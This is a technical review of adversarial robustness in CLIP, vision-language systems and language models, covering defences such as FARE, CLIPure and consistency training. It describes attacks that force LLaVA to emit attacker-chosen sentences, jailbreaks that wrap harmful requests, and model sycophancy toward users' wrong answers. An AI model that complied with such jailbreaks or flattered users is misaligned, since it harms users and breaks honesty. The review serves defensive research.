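CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pictures with captions, so that a picture and a fitting text get vectors that point in similar directions. These vectors are called embeddings, and an image's embedding is its representation at the encoder's output. To classify a photograph, a program embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a horse" for each class and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the photograph. The logits are therefore

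$$f_k(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \psi(t_k)\big),$$

where $t_k$ is the sentence for class $k$. This is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no extra training for a new set of classes.

The sentence embeddings do the same job as the rows of $W_4$ in the small classifier at the start, except that users can replace them at any time. A shift at right angles to those rows is harmless in an ordinary classifier, but in CLIP, a shift that doesn't affect the choice between horse and deer may change the answer when someone asks about the weather or the colour of the grass. The total size of the divergence should therefore matter more for CLIP than for a classifier with fixed classes.

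Many other systems build on CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which caption pictures and answer questions about them, run each picture through a frozen copy of the encoder and feed the output to a language model. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered photographs to disrupt OpenFlamingo's captions, then showed them to LLaVA, which has a different language model. LLaVA's caption-quality score fell from 115.5 on clean photographs to 25.5. Images made against LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. Liu et al. (2025) designed MT-AdvCLIP to attack systems that share an encoder, and report that it raised the average success rate against CLIP-based models for several tasks by over 39% without a larger perturbation budget.

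### Training the encoder to hold its embeddings still

Mao and colleagues had already made CLIP more robust in 2023 with TeCoA, which is ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet with the cosines as logits. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that TeCoA considers only the sentences for ImageNet's classes, so it can badly distort the embeddings for anything else. TeCoA also ignores the length of an embedding, which doesn't affect the cosine but does affect LLaVA and OpenFlamingo.

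Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor sentences. It starts from the original CLIP encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, and trains a copy $\phi$ to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

PGD searches for the image change that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, and training then reduces that distance. Because the budget also allows no change, the loss limits how far the clean embedding can drift. If the loss is at most $D^2$ for an image, the new encoder's clean and attacked embeddings both lie within $D$ of the original clean embedding, so they are at most $2D$ apart.

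FARE uses only a divergence penalty, with no classification loss. The target is fixed, as it was for Liao and colleagues' denoiser, so shrinking or collapsing the embeddings would not help minimize the penalty. Unlike the denoiser's training, FARE is a form of adversarial training.

A low enough loss also guarantees the correct label if the original encoder classifies the clean image correctly. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosines of two image embeddings $u$ and $v$ with any text embedding differ by at most $2\|u - v\|/\|v\|$. Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and the attacked one is 0.1 away. Each cosine can then change by at most 0.02, so a class that leads by more than 0.04 still has the highest cosine.

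They trained for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The table compares encoders trained with perturbation limits of 2/255 and 4/255. The classification figures are averages over 13 datasets not used in this training, under the first two attacks of AutoAttack. The captions come from LLaVA, with each encoder replacing the original and nothing else retrained.

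| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 | Caption score, clean | Caption score at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 98.4 | 30.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 40.9 |

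FARE trained at 4/255 was about as robust as the matching TeCoA encoder. Its clean accuracy was 6.9 points higher than TeCoA's but 12 points lower than the original CLIP's. The loss was much larger on satellite photographs, where accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%.

On ImageNet itself, TeCoA, which trains with labels, did clearly better than FARE, with 44.3% accuracy against 33.3% at a test budget of 4/255. We would expect this if TeCoA protects the directions that its training classes use, while FARE spreads its protection over all directions. Which method is better depends on whether the defender knows the task in advance.

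FARE also prevented a more specific attack on LLaVA, in which the attacker changes a photograph to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence the attacker has chosen. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with the FARE encoder trained at that budget. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps per image. With 500 steps and a budget of 2/255, the attack succeeded only 59.3% of the time even against the original encoder, so a shorter test would have made an undefended system look partly robust. But forcing an exact sentence is much harder than spoiling a caption, and the caption score with FARE still fell from 102.4 to 40.9 under attack.

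In two smaller experiments, changing the details of the matching made little difference. Replacing the squared Euclidean distance with the L1 distance gave nearly the same accuracy. FARE matches only one vector per image, the class token, which summarises the whole image. Including every vector of the output layer in the loss took more memory and brought no improvement. LLaVA became more robust even though it uses the vectors for individual image patches from the second-to-last layer, which are not in the loss. Training evidently made the shared earlier layers more stable, which was necessary because the class token depends on them.

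### Later versions

Most of the methods that followed FARE try to recover some of the lost accuracy or combine its strengths with TeCoA's. *LORE* (2025) reports that larger training budgets sharply lower clean accuracy and make early training unstable. It explicitly limits how far the clean embeddings may move, which reduced both problems even at a budget of 10/255. According to *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Sim-CLIP matches the embeddings by cosine similarity instead of distance. Cosine similarity leaves their length free, which was one of the objections to TeCoA. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies FARE's idea to the text encoder, which FARE leaves unprotected.

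Other researchers returned to supervision by text, but with richer descriptions than a class name, as in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses fuller descriptions because images attacked with the usual short sentences may fail to fool CLIP when fuller descriptions replace those sentences. An encoder trained on such images has therefore been trained against too narrow a range of attacks. The paper reports better zero-shot robustness on 16 datasets after training with fuller descriptions. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one encoder with a FARE-type loss and another with a TeCoA-type loss, each on its own attacks, and combines them in a third.

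Independent evidence on FARE is unclear. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that a FARE encoder with 48.0% clean accuracy kept about 46% under seven attacks at 4/255. In Schlarmann and colleagues' own tests, a smaller FARE encoder with nearly the same clean accuracy, 48.6%, kept only 21.9% at 4/255. The seven attacks may have targeted the original CLIP instead of the FARE encoder, which would explain the difference. The lower figure is safer to rely on.

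### Moving the embeddings back at test time

Retraining lowers accuracy on clean images, so several groups leave CLIP unchanged and try to undo the shift at inference. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) takes the embedding of a possibly attacked image and moves it, in ten steps, towards where clean images usually lie. One version, CLIPure-Cos, increases the embedding's cosine similarity with that of the unfinished sentence "a photo of a." The other, CLIPure-Diff, uses part of the image generator DALL-E 2 to estimate how typical an embedding is.

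The accuracies reported for CLIPure-Cos were wrong. They were 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 17 points above the best model on RobustBench, and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255. In an appendix, Zhang, Bi and colleagues explain that a setting in their code stopped the attack from computing gradients through the correction steps. This accidental gradient masking meant the attacker could not tell how a change to the image would affect the corrected embedding.

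Square, AutoAttack's black-box attack, reduced CLIPure-Cos's accuracy to 3.32% on CIFAR-10. The appendix also explains why clean accuracy had looked so good. The gradient of the cosine is always at right angles to the embedding, and the steps were very large, so each step moved the embedding far to the side and the next moved it back. After ten steps, the embedding pointed in nearly its original direction, so the method had corrected very little.

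CLIPure-Diff did better under Square, averaging about 59% accuracy on the 13 datasets at 8/255. But its accuracy fell to 0.1% under BPDA, an attack that substitutes a simple approximation for a step whose gradient is hard to compute. The appendix still calls this version exceedingly robust, which contradicts its own result. Its comparison with FARE and TeCoA is also doubtful. The table gives both encoders almost exactly the clean accuracy of the undefended CLIP, far above what Schlarmann and colleagues measured for them, so the original encoder may have been tested under all three names.

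The weakness behind this unusual oversight is common. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced a defence called TTC, which adds a counter-perturbation to suspicious images, and tested it on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know about it. TTC treats an image as suspicious if its embedding moves unusually little when weak random noise is added, a property of attacked images that *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, TTC's accuracy at 4/255 ranged from 0.3% to 25.4% depending on what the attack tried to maximise. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* developed an adaptive attack for defences of this type, which markedly lowered the robustness of several of them across 13 datasets.

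*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) found a scoring error that particularly affects methods like these. Suppose CLIP classifies 700 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and the evaluator attacks all 1,000. The attack pushes each image away from its correct class, including the 300 that were already misclassified. A defence that reverses the push can overshoot and move some of those 300 into the correct class. If it restores 650 of the 700 and gains 100 of the 300, its robust accuracy is 75%, higher than CLIP's 70% on clean images. The remedy is to attack only the images that CLIP classifies correctly and leave the others unchanged.

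The TTC paper also reports that adding random noise to clean images moved the embeddings much less in adversarially fine-tuned encoders than in the original one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had seen the same in their adversarially trained classifier. The TTC paper describes this reduced sensitivity as a pitfall, since an encoder that ignores small variations in the pixels may also miss fine detail. The collapse on satellite photographs may be an example.

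### What counts as a small change to a text?

Text has no equivalent of an image perturbation budget such as 8/255. Words cannot be changed by a small fraction as pixel values can, and adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. Research on language models therefore often relies on a judgement about relevance instead. The experimenter adds or rewords context that should not affect the answer, and the altered prompt may be several times as long as the original.

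*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) studies two failures of this kind. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Here the clean prompt is a multiple-choice question, and the altered prompt adds that the user favours a particular wrong answer. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in extra text so that the model complies instead of refusing.

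To compare hidden layers, the experimenter must decide which representations to pair. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector for each token at every layer. Irpan and colleagues start at the end of the original and altered prompts and pair tokens backwards until the prompts differ. If a 30-token prompt gets 20 more tokens in front, the last 30 tokens match the original. Their vectors still differ, because each token's vector also depends on the tokens before it. When the added text comes at the end, only the marker that closes the prompt may match, so there is much less to compare. Irpan and colleagues also tried to match all positions, but training became unstable.

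### Matching activations or matching outputs

They first removed the divergence without any training. While Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, processed an altered prompt, they overwrote its activations at every layer and token with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the sycophantic answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Overwriting the twentieth layer alone raised the figure to only 65%.

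In the image classifiers, making one layer identical would have been enough. But a language model writes its answer word by word, and at each layer every new word draws on the prompt's vectors from that layer, so the added text can still influence the answer through the layers below the twentieth.

Activation consistency training (ACT) tries to build this effect into the weights. If $p$ is the clean prompt and $p'$ the altered one, it minimises

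$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|z_{l,t}(p') - z^{\text{orig}}_{l,t}(p)\big\|^2,$$

where $t$ runs over the matching tokens, $l$ over all the layers, and "orig" marks the model before training. The loss resembles FARE's, with the original model's clean representation as a fixed target. But it applies to every layer, and the altered prompts are a prepared set, with no search for the worst one against the current model.

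The alternative, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from Chua and colleagues. The original model answers the clean prompt, and training then raises the probability of that same answer $y$ to the altered prompt by minimising $-\log P(y \mid p')$. It places no demand on the hidden layers. Irpan and colleagues ran both methods on the same five models. The jailbreak figures are for ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, where lower is better:

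| Model | Avoids sycophancy: original | ACT | BCT | Jailbreaks succeed: original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

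ACT and BCT perform almost equally well on sycophancy. On jailbreaks, BCT, which matches outputs, does better every time, usually by a wide margin. Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT either to be too hard to train or to work much better than BCT, and they say they were wrong.

Part of BCT's advantage comes from refusing more often in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 88.3% of requests that look harmful but are not after ACT, and 75.5% after BCT. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 27B answered about 91% of such requests after BCT and 97% after ACT, a small difference compared with the gap between 11.0% and 56.3% on jailbreaks. There were only 191 harmless requests, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

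The pairing of tokens probably handicaps ACT too, since some jailbreaks add text at the end, where few tokens match. ACT may also do worse because it penalises a shift in any direction equally, whereas BCT penalises only what changes the answer. Logit pairing had the same weakness in the horse and deer example.

When BCT trained Gemma 3 4B to match outputs, the distance between its hidden-layer activations rose, yet the model became as resistant to sycophancy as it did under ACT. ACT also did not noticeably reduce BCT's loss. Resistance to sycophancy can therefore improve equally whether the divergence grows or shrinks.

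However, if the distance that rose is the one in ACT's loss, it is measured from the altered prompt in the trained model to the clean prompt in the *original* model. Any training that changes the model's activations in general would increase this distance, even if the activations for both prompts shifted in the same way. Measuring both prompts in the trained model, and dividing the distance between them by the typical distance between unrelated prompts, would show whether they moved apart.

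Combining BCT and ACT did not improve on BCT alone. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.6% of jailbreaks succeeded after training with both and 5.7% after BCT alone, averaged over two test sets. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradient overwhelmed ACT's, which had a very small weight. When ACT could change only the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers, the model avoided sycophancy 60.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% when all layers could change. Some of the useful correction therefore happens in the earlier layers.

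Both methods have the same limit as FARE because all three use the original model as their teacher. FARE preserves the embedding of a clean photograph even if CLIP misclassifies it, and consistency training can make a language model consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only prompts that the model handled safely in their clean form. The danger seems real, since *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites Africa and Mani, who found that such training can worsen a model's existing misbehaviour.

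### Attacking the activations instead

Casper and colleagues (2024) apply latent adversarial training to language models. This method had improved image classifiers when used on a deep layer. Unlike text, activations are lists of numbers, so an attacker who can alter them can make small changes of a fixed size and follow the gradient to the worst one, as with images. Also as with images, some of these changes may not correspond to any possible prompt.

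Unlike ACT, latent adversarial training doesn't pull activations back to their clean values, and some other defences deliberately move representations apart. Irpan and colleagues mention one that increases the distance between safe and unsafe responses, and another that scrambles activations when they appear harmful. They list latent adversarial training as related work that needs an adversarial loop, which takes a lot of compute. They did not compare it with ACT or BCT, so their results can't show whether it handles jailbreaks better than matching the activations does.

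## Does the divergence cause the vulnerability or only accompany it?

Divergence is part of how every attack works, but its size alone doesn't determine whether the attack succeeds. Networks can be fragile despite little divergence or robust despite a lot. The predicted class changes only if the representation moves far enough in a harmful direction to cross the decision boundary. Rival explanations of adversarial vulnerability mostly concern why networks have such directions, so the causes they propose could act through divergence.

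### The premises

The argument that divergence is the leading cause of vulnerability needs three premises:

1. An attack that changes the network's answer changes its representation at every layer.
2. More divergence means more vulnerability.
3. This is because divergence produces the errors, and not because something else affects both.

The first premise is true by construction, but it explains little because it holds for any two images with different labels, including ordinary photographs of a horse and a deer. It also holds at the input, where the attacked image must differ from the clean one in at least one pixel, yet that difference alone does not explain the error.

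The claim that more divergence means more vulnerability could be false, so the argument depends on it. Madaan and colleagues provide the data for a first test. They measured their divergence score $V$ and the accuracy under PGD for eight kinds of training:

| Training | MNIST: $V$ | Robust accuracy | CIFAR-10: $V$ | Robust accuracy | CIFAR-100: $V$ | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
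| Standard | 0.129 | 0.0% | 0.077 | 13.8% | 0.143 | 2.8% |
| Standard, with Bayesian pruning | 0.091 | 0.0% | 0.037 | 14.3% | 0.067 | 3.1% |
| Adversarial | 0.045 | 88.0% | 0.050 | 49.9% | 0.079 | 19.1% |
| Adversarial, with Bayesian weights | 0.364 | 88.4% | 0.267 | 51.9% | 0.446 | 19.4% |
| Adversarial, from a pretrained network | 0.412 | 88.3% | 0.041 | 52.3% | 0.071 | 19.9% |
| Adversarial, with weight pruning | 0.041 | 88.5% | 0.034 | 47.4% | 0.060 | 19.7% |
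| TRADES | 0.037 | 89.7% | 0.045 | 52.1% | 0.065 | 21.2% |
| Full method of Madaan and colleagues | 0.017 | 91.3% | 0.019 | 56.2% | 0.035 | 22.4% |

One exception is the pruned CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier, which diverges less than the adversarially trained one but is far less robust. Another is the adversarially trained network with Bayesian weights, which diverges more than three times as much as the standard network (0.267 against 0.077) but is far more robust (51.9% against 13.8%). Both exceptions also appear on CIFAR-10 when the attacks come from another network. On MNIST, starting adversarial training from a pretrained network gives nine times the divergence of ordinary adversarial training but nearly the same robust accuracy.

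Despite these exceptions, networks with less divergence tend to be more robust. If the eight networks are ranked by divergence and by robust accuracy, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.3 on CIFAR-10, −0.6 on MNIST and −0.7 on CIFAR-100. The negative sign fits the premise, but with only eight networks, chance could produce any of these values. The trend is clearest among four of the adversarially trained networks (ordinary adversarial training, pretraining, TRADES and the full method). On both CIFAR datasets, the less these four diverge, the more robust they are.

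### Could scale explain the exceptions?

$V$ depends on the scale of the activations, so scale alone may explain some of the exceptions, such as the high MNIST score after pretraining.

The network with Bayesian weights learns a range of plausible values for each weight and draws from that range when it runs. If Madaan and colleagues drew new weights for the attacked image, part of the divergence they measured came from the new weights rather than the attack, because even two passes of the same clean image would differ.

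Pruning also lowers $V$, because removed features count as zero. With the same correction as for the full method earlier, the features that survive Bayesian pruning on CIFAR-10 change by about 0.15 on average, twice as much as in the standard network, so the pruned network's fragility is no longer an exception. But the full method then becomes a large exception, because its corrected score is roughly the same as the standard network's although its robust accuracy is four times as high.

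Comparing two attacks on a single network avoids the problem of scale. Madaan and colleagues attacked each network directly, and also with images made to fool a different network:

| CIFAR-10 network | $V$, direct attack | $V$, transferred attack | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.077 | 0.065 | 13.8% | 41.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.050 | 0.047 | 49.9% | 63.7% |

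The transferred attack causes less divergence and fewer errors, as the premise predicts, but the two don't fall in proportion. In the adversarially trained network, divergence falls by 6%, which is about the variation between training runs, while the accuracy loss falls by more than a third. The transferred attack probably moves the representation almost as far, but in less harmful directions. $V$ averages over the whole network, so it could also hide a larger difference in the last layers.

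### Direction and margin

In the last layer, a short shift can cause an error when a much longer one does not, as the horse and deer example showed. If the logits of two classes differ by $w \cdot z$, where $w = (1, 0)$, and the clean input has a margin of 1, then shifting $z$ by $(0, 5)$ leaves the margin unchanged, while shifting it by $(-1.1, 0)$ makes the margin negative and causes an error.

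With more classes, let $\Delta = z(x') - z(x)$ be the shift in the last hidden layer. For each wrong class $j$, let $u_j$ be the weight row of the correct class minus the row of class $j$, and let $m_j$ be the correct class's lead over $j$ on the clean image. After the attack, the lead is

$$m_j + u_j \cdot \Delta = m_j + \|u_j\|\,\|\Delta\| \cos\theta_j,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the shift and $u_j$. The cosine is never below −1, so the attack can't reduce the lead by more than $\|u_j\|\,\|\Delta\|$. The class therefore cannot change if

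$$\|u_j\|\,\|\Delta\| < m_j \quad \text{for every wrong class } j.$$

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-class example, the shift of $(0, 5)$ violates it, since 5 is greater than 1, but does no harm.

The formula contains the size of the shift, its direction and the margin, but a divergence penalty directly controls only the size. If the margin is 1 and $u_j$ has length 1, a shift smaller than 1 cannot change the answer. Halving a shift from 1.8 to 0.9 therefore guarantees the correct answer, but halving one from 10 to 5 does not.

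The ratio $\|u_j\|\,\|\Delta\| / m_j$ also solves the problem of scale, because halving the representation and doubling the last layer's weights leaves it unchanged. Publishing it for the eight networks would have made it possible to compare their last layers.

The direction of a shift matters more as the number of features grows. In a layer with 512 features, a shift in a random direction typically has about 4% of its length along a given $u_j$. Such a shift could typically be about 23 times longer than the guarantee allows before it threatened the class.

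Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested the effect of a perturbation's direction in the image itself, holding its size constant. They used the standard WideResNet-28-10 from RobustBench and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they found a PGD perturbation and blended it in varying proportions with each of 100 random perturbations, rescaling each blend to the same Euclidean length.

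Accuracy dropped abruptly as the blend turned from a random perturbation towards the PGD one, typically falling from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the way. A minority of images already lay close to the decision boundary, and random perturbations of the same length often fooled the network on those.

Liu and Wei model this with a threshold. A perturbation succeeds if its component along the adversarial direction exceeds some value $\gamma$, and its other components hardly matter. This applies the last layer's rule to pixels. Under this model, at most $(\varepsilon/\gamma)^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can succeed within a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon$. If the threshold is a third of the budget, at most nine such directions can succeed, out of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The model is approximate because real attacks also exploit the decision boundary's curvature.

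Random noise of a similar size is a simpler comparison. Lee and Vijayan (2023), in *Analysis of functional neural codes of deep learning models*, ran PGD with a budget of 1/255 on 500 ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 77.8% to 3.6%, and that of a ResNet-50 from 93.0% to 6.6%. Random noise of up to 1/255 per pixel value did not change the accuracy of either network.

They also compared the hidden layers by summarising each channel by its maximum, average, spread and centre of activity. They then used the summaries of ordinary images to train separate grids of 400 reference points for different blocks of layers. The reference points most similar to an image's summaries determine its position on a grid. The attack hardly moved images on the first block's grid but moved them noticeably on the fourth block's. Noise moved them little on any grid.

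In this experiment, divergence and errors were either both present or both absent, which fits the view that divergence causes the errors. The experiment can't show whether the size or the direction of the divergence matters in the deep layers, because the noise produced too little divergence there. The noise was also a weak control. All its values were between 0 and 1/255, so it mostly just brightened the whole picture slightly.

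### Correcting an image without restoring it

Diffusion purification helps protect classifiers from attacks even though it moves attacked images further from their clean versions. It should fail if closeness to the clean image is what makes a network robust. The method adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures), and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its inventors suggested that it recovers the clean image from the attacked one.

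Liu and Wei found the opposite on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, purification raised the average Euclidean distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64, yet accuracy under PGD was 71.9%. Most of this apparent robustness came from gradient masking, because the defence uses random numbers that the attacker can't predict. When the attacker knew them, accuracy fell to 23.7%, still far above the undefended classifier's 0%.

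Distance in pixels may be the wrong measure, since moving a picture by a single pixel can change many values without changing what it shows. Liu and Wei therefore also compared CLIP embeddings of the images. The table shows the results for different amounts of purification, with the random numbers known to the attacker:

| Noising steps | Change in CLIP distance to the clean image | Compression rate | Accuracy under PGD |
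|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.029 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 20 | −0.025 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| 50 | −0.008 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | +0.016 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | +0.033 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

Light purification brought the embedding closer to that of the clean image but gave almost no robustness, while heavy purification moved it further away and gave the most robustness. Across the methods and settings tested, robustness did not consistently track either this distance or a measure of how closely the purified images, as a set, resembled clean ones.

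The compression rate did track it. Liu and Wei purify both the clean image and a slightly changed version with the same random numbers, then divide the distance between the results by the original distance:

$$\frac{\|f(x + \delta) - f(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

This is the purifier's amplification factor, averaged over random perturbations. A rate of 0.231 means the purifier shrinks a perturbation to less than a quarter of its size. The two images end up close to each other, though both may be far from the original photograph.

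The rate also predicts robust accuracy. Shrinking a perturbation of 8/255 to 0.231 of its size leaves about 1.8/255. Liu and Wei measured how large a perturbation the classifier needed to make an error on each purified clean image, and counted the images that needed more than 1.8/255. This predicted a robust accuracy of 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%. For two other ways of running the diffusion model, they predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9% for one, and predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9% for the other.

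This supports a version of the divergence account. If the purifier counts as the first part of the network, the divergence is the distance between the two purified images, not between a purified image and the original photograph. Reducing that distance made the system more robust, even though the classifier stayed the same.

Size may predict robustness so well here because the purifier shrinks nearly all directions, including the harmful ones. If every component shrinks by the same factor, the harmful component shrinks in proportion to the total. A divergence penalty might not shrink the harmful component, because training can lower the penalty by shrinking harmless components first. The experiments also measured compression in the image, not in the classifier's hidden layers.

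### Cases that divergence does not explain

A linear classifier has no hidden layers, but attacks can fool it too. Suppose it scores a CIFAR-10 image by multiplying each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction lowers the score by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

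Changes of the same size with random signs typically alter the score by only about 0.02, because they mostly cancel out. Thousands of tiny changes add up when they all move the score in the same direction. Vulnerability therefore doesn't require distorted hidden features, although they could still be its main cause in deep networks.

A different difficulty comes from an attack by Sabour and colleagues, which aims at a hidden layer instead of the output. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the problem that it solves. Starting from a source image $x_s$ and a guide image $x_g$, the attacker looks for

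$$\arg\min_{x'} \|z_l(x') - z_l(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x_s\|_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

If the source image shows a horse and the guide image shows a deer, the resulting image still looks like the horse, but its representation resembles the deer's. Sabour and colleagues also turned such representations back into pictures, which resembled the guide images, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

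The attacked image's representation in the hidden layer is far from that of its clean version, so the attack causes divergence. But "distortion" is a misleading word for this, because the attacked picture of a horse can have a representation that would be normal for a picture of a deer.

Networks can also make errors with no divergence at all. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for pairs of images that belong to different classes but get identical logits. They built an invertible network, which loses no information, so that any output can be traced back to exactly one image. Its output consists of the logits $z_s$ and a much longer list of remaining numbers, $z_n$, that the classifier ignores. They took the logits of one image and the remaining numbers of another, and computed the image that produces this combination:

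$$x^* = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\, z_n(x_2)\big).$$

On ImageNet, the new image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 logits as the first, so the network gave both the same label, although a person would say they show different things. The invertible network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, so it was not an unusually poor classifier. A gradient-based search for images with matching logits produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152.

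The complete representations of these images differ in $z_n$, which shows how much of a representation can change without affecting the answer. The images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the changes to them are large.

Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same image can count as either kind of failure, depending on the starting point. If a network calls a picture of a horse a deer, the picture's logits have moved too much relative to the clean photograph of that horse, but too little relative to a photograph of a deer with the same logits, because the subject has changed and the logits haven't. Sabour's attack gives a similar result in a hidden layer, where the attacked image is far from its source and close to its guide, and neither distance is good or bad in itself.

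Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations are more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. Some of these changes fit within the usual kind of perturbation budget. A defence that makes a network less sensitive can therefore keep its representations too close together, so that the prediction stays the same when it should change.

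### Detecting attacks by distance

If attacks worked by producing abnormal activations, a detector should be able to recognise attacked images by how far their activations are from normal ones. Before applying their voting defence, which relies on the middle blocks, Sun and colleagues check whether an image has been attacked. They average the cosine similarity between the image and each class centre over several layers, and flag the image if the highest average is below 0.6855.

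The detector caught 80.28% of the images attacked with Auto-PGD when used with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the reported rate for a ResNet-18 is 82.8%. It also raises false alarms. Adding the detector and the voting scheme lowered the ResNet-20's accuracy on clean images from 92.03% to 82.77%, so the detector must have flagged at least 9% of them.

How early an attack becomes detectable depends on the method. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) trained small networks to compress and rebuild the representations of clean images at several layers of a ResNet and a DenseNet. If one of these networks rebuilds a representation badly, that representation is probably unlike those of clean images.

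Images attacked with FGSM stood out after the first block. Those attacked with PGD, Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, stayed close to normal data for several layers and stood out mainly in the last ones. Wójcik and colleagues also found that a larger perturbation budget pushed representations away from the normal data more than it moved them within the normal range.

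These results probably overstate how well detection works, because attacks on an undefended classifier aren't designed to keep the activations normal. An attacker who knew about the detector could aim for high similarity to a class centre, much as Sabour and colleagues aimed to match the representation of a guide image.

These detectors measure the distance from typical images, so they can miss an attacked image whose representation is far from that of its clean version but typical of another class. A missed attack is therefore not evidence against divergence, but it does count against the narrower claim that errors come from abnormal activations.

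### Rival explanations

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict an image's class, but that a small change to the image can reverse. Suppose that most horse photographs in a training set have a faint texture that deer photographs lack. A network that uses the texture will classify more images correctly. An attacker can then add the texture to a picture of a deer, and the network will treat it as evidence of a horse, as it learned to do in training.

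On this account, the network relies on evidence that people don't notice, rather than malfunctioning in its hidden layers. A defence has to stop it from using that evidence, which would also reduce accuracy on clean images, as adversarial training usually does.

Superposition is a more geometric explanation. A network may represent more features than a layer has dimensions, in which case the directions that stand for different features can't all be perpendicular. Suppose that feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

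$$v_j \cdot z = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), this interference stays manageable on natural images because most features are inactive, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. For example, suppose 40 features each overlap with the "deer" feature by 0.1. A clean photograph of a horse that fully activates three of them produces interference of 0.3. An attack that activates all 40 at a strength of 0.2 produces interference of 0.8.

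Small artificial networks behave as this account predicts. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper expresses doubt about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) finds about twice as much average interference in a non-robust model as in a robust one. Attacks on the non-robust model activated many interfering features at once, whereas in the robust model attacked inputs activated few, about as many as clean inputs did.

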